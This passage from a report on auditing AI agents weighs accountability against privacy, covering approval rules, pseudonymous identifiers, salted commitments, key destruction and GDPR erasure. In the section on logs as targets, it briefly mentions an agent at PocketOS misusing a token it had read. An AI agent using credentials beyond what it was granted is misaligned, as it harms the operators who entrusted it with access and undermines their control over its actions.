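| FINRA Rule 3110 | A registered principal, who must review a firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence | Probably not, though software may help select what to review | A FINRA notice or an amended rule |
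| NIST AC-5 | Different "individuals" | Unclear | The planned overlay for agents |
| AS 2201 | A competent person with authority, or an automated control | Yes for fixed code, unclear for a model | Guidance from the SEC or the US audit regulator |

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reads FINRA's 2026 report as expecting "at least some level of human oversight and/or modified quality control testing". Based on the "and/or", a broker could argue that thorough testing is enough for some uses. But this is a law firm's interpretation, and Rule 3110 still calls for a registered principal, a person with a professional qualification.

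NIST's AU-10 covers a process that acts on behalf of an individual. If a checking agent acts on Daniel's behalf and only he can direct it, the company could argue that two individuals still share the work, each through software. That argument fails if Maya or the purchasing agent can direct the checking agent. An overlay that required separate controllers and a named person responsible for each agent would settle most of this. It would also need a rule on whether Daniel can be held accountable for approvals he never saw.

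Until then, the company can ask its auditor before the year begins whether the model's approvals will count. If it waits until January and the answer is no, it will already have made 360 payments without an approval the auditor accepts.

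## How much the records should reveal about the people behind an agent

An auditor who opens the evidence file for the €18,400 payment learns what Maya asked for, when she asked and how long Daniel took to approve the order. Few people would object to that in a dispute over lost money. But agents also arrange medical appointments and look for jobs, and equally detailed records of those tasks could do real harm if misused.

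### The case for a traceable person

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that only attribution gives an injured party a legal remedy. Monitoring an agent, rating its reputation and restricting its actions all help, but even perfect monitoring of an anonymous agent leaves the injured party with nobody to sue. They concede that tracing can lead to a straw man who registered the agent for someone else. Srinivasan (2026) similarly argues that unless each agent in a chain has a verifiable identity, even perfect logs can't connect the harm to the developer of the agent that caused it.

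Estonia intends to give agents official "AI ID codes", according to Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*. In the United States, Senate bill S. 5051 would have NIST find or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions in a way that can be audited, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording detailed content as well as identity. It calls for developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

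### The case for disclosing little

After the IETF's November meeting, Flanagan wrote that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But a service can often check that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. An agent's instructions can also reveal far more about a person than a browsing history can. Flanagan contrasts visits to several airline websites, which suggest that someone is planning a trip, with an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the person to a job interview without the employer finding out.

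Suppose a traveller named Jonas uses an agent that shows the same identifier to an airline, a hotel and a recruitment site. The three can then combine what they know about him into a profile. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation's white paper, warns that the traceability auditors need also makes such profiles possible. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge this problem in their own design. The identifier that links one task's records for an auditor also lets services follow the user, and the context sent with it reveals the task's rough size and who took part earlier.

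Leaving out identifiers gives only partial protection. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied an observer who sees only which sites an agent visits and when, such as an internet provider or an employer's firewall. The agents visited 70 to 140 domains per question. From these traces, the researchers recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts and, over several sessions, up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Defences made the attack 29% less effective on average. A flight search probably involves fewer sites, and the study assumed that users had no VPN. Still, if Jonas uses his agent on the office network, his employer might learn of the interview without seeing any audit record.

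Websites can also recognise the agent software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which six agent products were told apart with 100% accuracy from their network traffic and behaviour on the page. This identifies the product but not Jonas. A stable identifier in the audit records would remove the remaining guesswork.

### What each party needs to know

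| Party | Maya's invoice | Jonas's flight |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The company's identity, the sum, the account and proof that the company authorized the order, but not Maya's name | For a search, the route, the date and any assistance he needs. For a ticket, also his name and payment. Never the interview or his price limit |
| Operator | Who asked, which copy of the agent acted, who approved and where the account number came from | The task and its limits while the agent works, and afterwards only enough to answer a complaint |
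| Later investigator | All of this for the disputed payment, including the link to Maya | The limits Jonas set, the offer the agent accepted and the ticket, but not his reason for travelling |

Maya's operator is her employer, which has good reason to know who spends its money. The company that sells Jonas his agent is his operator, but it has much less reason to keep a record of his job search.

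### Authority without a name

The vendor of Jonas's agent can give him a different identifier at each service. It computes them with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key:

```
id_airline = HMAC(K, "jonas" || "airline.example")
id_hotel   = HMAC(K, "jonas" || "hotel.example")
```

The airline sees the same identifier whenever Jonas's agent returns, so it can find his earlier searches or block abuse. It can't match that identifier with the one the hotel sees, unless Jonas gives both services the same email address. The vendor can match the two because it holds `K`.

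Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest such identifiers for services that don't need to link their records. If only an auditor needs to follow the task, the agent can encrypt the common identifier so that only this auditor can read it. At a company's boundary, an opaque reference can replace the list of people and agents involved. The payment service would then record "ref-81c2", and only Maya's employer could look up that it refers to Maya and the purchasing agent. The payment service would depend on the employer to identify her honestly. The employer could guard against later changes to this link by recording it in its own log, in sealed form, before the next checkpoint.

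Authority can work in a similar way:

1. The agent finds a flight for €240, and the vendor checks it against Jonas's limit of €300.
2. The vendor signs an authorization for this exact offer and ties it to a key that the agent created for this airline.
3. The airline checks the signature and the key. It asks for Jonas's name only when it issues the ticket.

The authorization shouldn't mention the €300, since the airline could then raise its price. The agent also needs a new key for each service, because a reused key works as an identifier. Anonymous credentials go further by letting an agent produce a fresh proof of its authority each time, so that even the issuer can't link the visits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes them as promising but difficult to combine with existing standards and regulation.

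*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) applies the same principle to the policy gate. Software on the agent's side reduces fields before sending them to the gate. The gate needs only one bit, `payee_known`, to enforce a rule about known suppliers. For the account ending in 7714, a "false" would have been enough to stop the payment. The payment memo stays on the agent's side. In Oswal's reference set of 19 fields, 11 reached the gate unchanged, six in reduced form and two not at all.

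Such reductions are easy to get wrong. Oswal's first version was supposed to remove record numbers from file paths, but it let "patient-record-778812" through because the number was part of a longer name. The corrected version drops the whole file name.

### Why a plain hash does not hide an account number

Oswal's log stores a hash of the full request, so an auditor who obtains the original can check that it matches. Anyone else with access to the log can test guesses about the request in the same way. The signed receipts described earlier have this weakness too if they record the receiving account as a plain hash.

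A German account number has ten digits, so a bank can have at most 10 billion of them. An intruder who knows the bank can hash every possible number and look for a match. One graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second:

```
10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds
```

The hash function can't be reversed, but an intruder with a list of the company's 400 suppliers could find the hashed name in at most 400 guesses. Oswal's hash is harder to attack because it covers all the fields of a request together, so the intruder has to guess every field correctly. A long memo makes that difficult, but a payment with a known sum and an empty memo gets little protection.

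A salted commitment solves this by adding a random value, the salt:

```
c = H(r || account_number)
```

The company picks a new 32-byte `r` for every record, puts `c` in the log and keeps `r` and the account number in a separate store. In a dispute, it gives both to the investigator, who recomputes `c`. The company can't substitute another account, because it would need a second input with the same hash. An outsider would have to guess both the account number and `r`, which has 2^256 possible values. If the company commits to each field separately, it can reveal the account without revealing the memo. *Mandato* (2026) proposes hash commitments for the sensitive details of tool calls, to retain less personal data.

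### Keys that someone can destroy

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full records but encrypt each one with its own key. A master secret produces a key for each batch of records, and the batch key produces the record keys:

```
K_t     = HKDF(master, batch_t)
k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, record_i)
```

HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, produces a separate key for each record from `K_t`. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives three keys and can't compute the others. This limit holds only while the audit is cooperative. If a court orders the company to hand over `K_t`, the recipient can read the whole batch.

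To erase a record, the company must destroy more than the key for that record, because anyone with the batch key `K_t` can derive the record's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the company must destroy or replace the batch key. But under their formula, the master secret can reproduce the batch key, so the company would have to destroy that secret too. A random key for each record or person would be easier to destroy separately.

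*aiAuthZ* (2026) deletes the encrypted contents once the retention period ends, but keeps the row, marks it as redacted and records the redaction in the log. The hash chain still passes every check because it covers a digest of the content and the decision. But if the digest is a plain hash of something guessable, people can still test a guess after the deletion by hashing it and comparing the result.

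### What European data-protection guidance requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and in many cases people can demand that it be erased. A log that reveals every deletion conflicts with both rules. The most relevant official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

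The guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them exclude chains that a single organisation runs for itself, but their reasoning still fits a company's hash-chained log fairly well. The Board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and it says the lifetime of a chain isn't automatically a suitable retention period. If the system wasn't designed to allow deletion, the operator may have to delete the whole chain.

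| What the chain contains | The Board's view | What remains after erasure elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Strongly discouraged | Everything |
| Encrypted data | Still personal data | Unreadable data, unless the key has leaked or someone breaks the encryption |
| Plain hash | Generally not enough protection on a public chain | A hash against which anyone can test guesses |
| Salted or keyed hash | Still personal data, but safer | A hash that nobody should be able to link to the person |
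| Commitment that hides its content perfectly | One of the better options if data must be on the chain | A useless number |

Destroying a key can therefore contribute to erasure, but it isn't always enough. The Board's test is whether anyone could still identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A company would have to destroy every copy of the key, including backups, and make sure that the remaining times, names and identifiers don't identify Jonas. It can also delete the encrypted data if it keeps the data in its own storage, but deletion is hardly possible on a public blockchain. If the company does all of this and uses a salted commitment in the log, it has a good argument that it has complied. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no legal claim for their own method, because its legal effect depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the retention policy.

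After erasure, the log can still prove that a record existed at 14:02 and perhaps that the gate allowed the payment, but nobody can check the account number against the supplier list any more. The EDPB says that such an anonymised entry loses its meaning and serves only to verify the entries around it.

The company usually doesn't have to erase evidence it still needs. The GDPR makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, and EU anti-money-laundering rules require the firms they cover to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. The AI Act's six-month minimum may also apply to some logs. Maya's employer can therefore keep the order and Daniel's approval for years and delete her conversation with the agent much sooner, provided it encrypted the conversation under a different key. Jonas's vendor could delete his reason for travelling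 once it has booked the flight.

### Disclosure only on a defined request

China has built a national system, described by He and colleagues, that separates an agent's identity from its owner's. Several of these researchers work for institutions that take part in the system. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person and sends the State Information Center a reference number without a name. The Center links this number to the person's agents. Services see only that an agent belongs to a verified person. To trace an agent to its owner, a legal authority first obtains the reference number from the Center and then the name from the Ministry.

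Neither agency can identify the owner alone, but both belong to the same state, which can compel them both despite the cryptography. He and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the system with two alternatives. In one, users decide what to disclose, so a dishonest user can refuse. In the other, several parties each hold part of a key, which makes improper tracing harder but can block a proper request. They base the choice on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state, and advise against state-run escrow where courts can't restrain the authorities.

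A contract could do the same for Maya's invoice. The payment service would see only the opaque reference, and the employer would have to identify the people behind it within, say, five days of a documented dispute.

### The log as a target

Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log may contain the task, the agent's reasoning, personal data it retrieved and the contents of its tokens, which makes the log a valuable target. If a recorder had saved everything that PocketOS's agent read, the log would have included the token that the agent misused, and an intruder could have found it there. If nobody can edit the log, the company can't remove the token and has to cancel it. Recorders should therefore remove known secrets before writing to the log.

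The log also shows when Maya works and how quickly Daniel approves payments, so a manager could use it to monitor staff or rank them by speed. The company could store prompts separately from payment records, require two people to open them and log every access.

Disclosure can also grow without anyone noticing. In a system like Oswal's, an administrator can change one setting and start sending email subjects to the log, and no action would be refused as a result. Oswal addresses this with a limit on the agent's side that can only reduce what the agent sends, but the limit is off by default.

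### What would settle the dispute

An experiment could settle some of the facts the two sides disagree about. Researchers could take 100 past disputes and prepare three versions of the records, one with full names and content, one with separate identifiers and sealed content that investigators can request, and one with almost nothing. Investigators would try to find the cause and the responsible party. A second team would get only what the services see, and would try to link visits by the same person and guess their purpose. If investigators solved 95 disputes with sealed records and 97 with full ones, and the second team linked far fewer visits with sealed records than with full ones, full disclosure would be hard to justify. If investigators solved only 60 with sealed records, advocates of attribution would have the better case, at least for payments.

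A data protection authority or a court would have to decide whether destroying a key counts as erasure, because an experiment can't settle that question. The decision would have to be about a real log, including its backups and remaining metadata.

Whether disclosure on request works depends on how the authorities behave. He and colleagues published their paper before the Chinese system's launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and promised measurements in a later version. The most useful figures would be how many tracing requests the two agencies received, how many they refused and how often the trace led to the person responsible.
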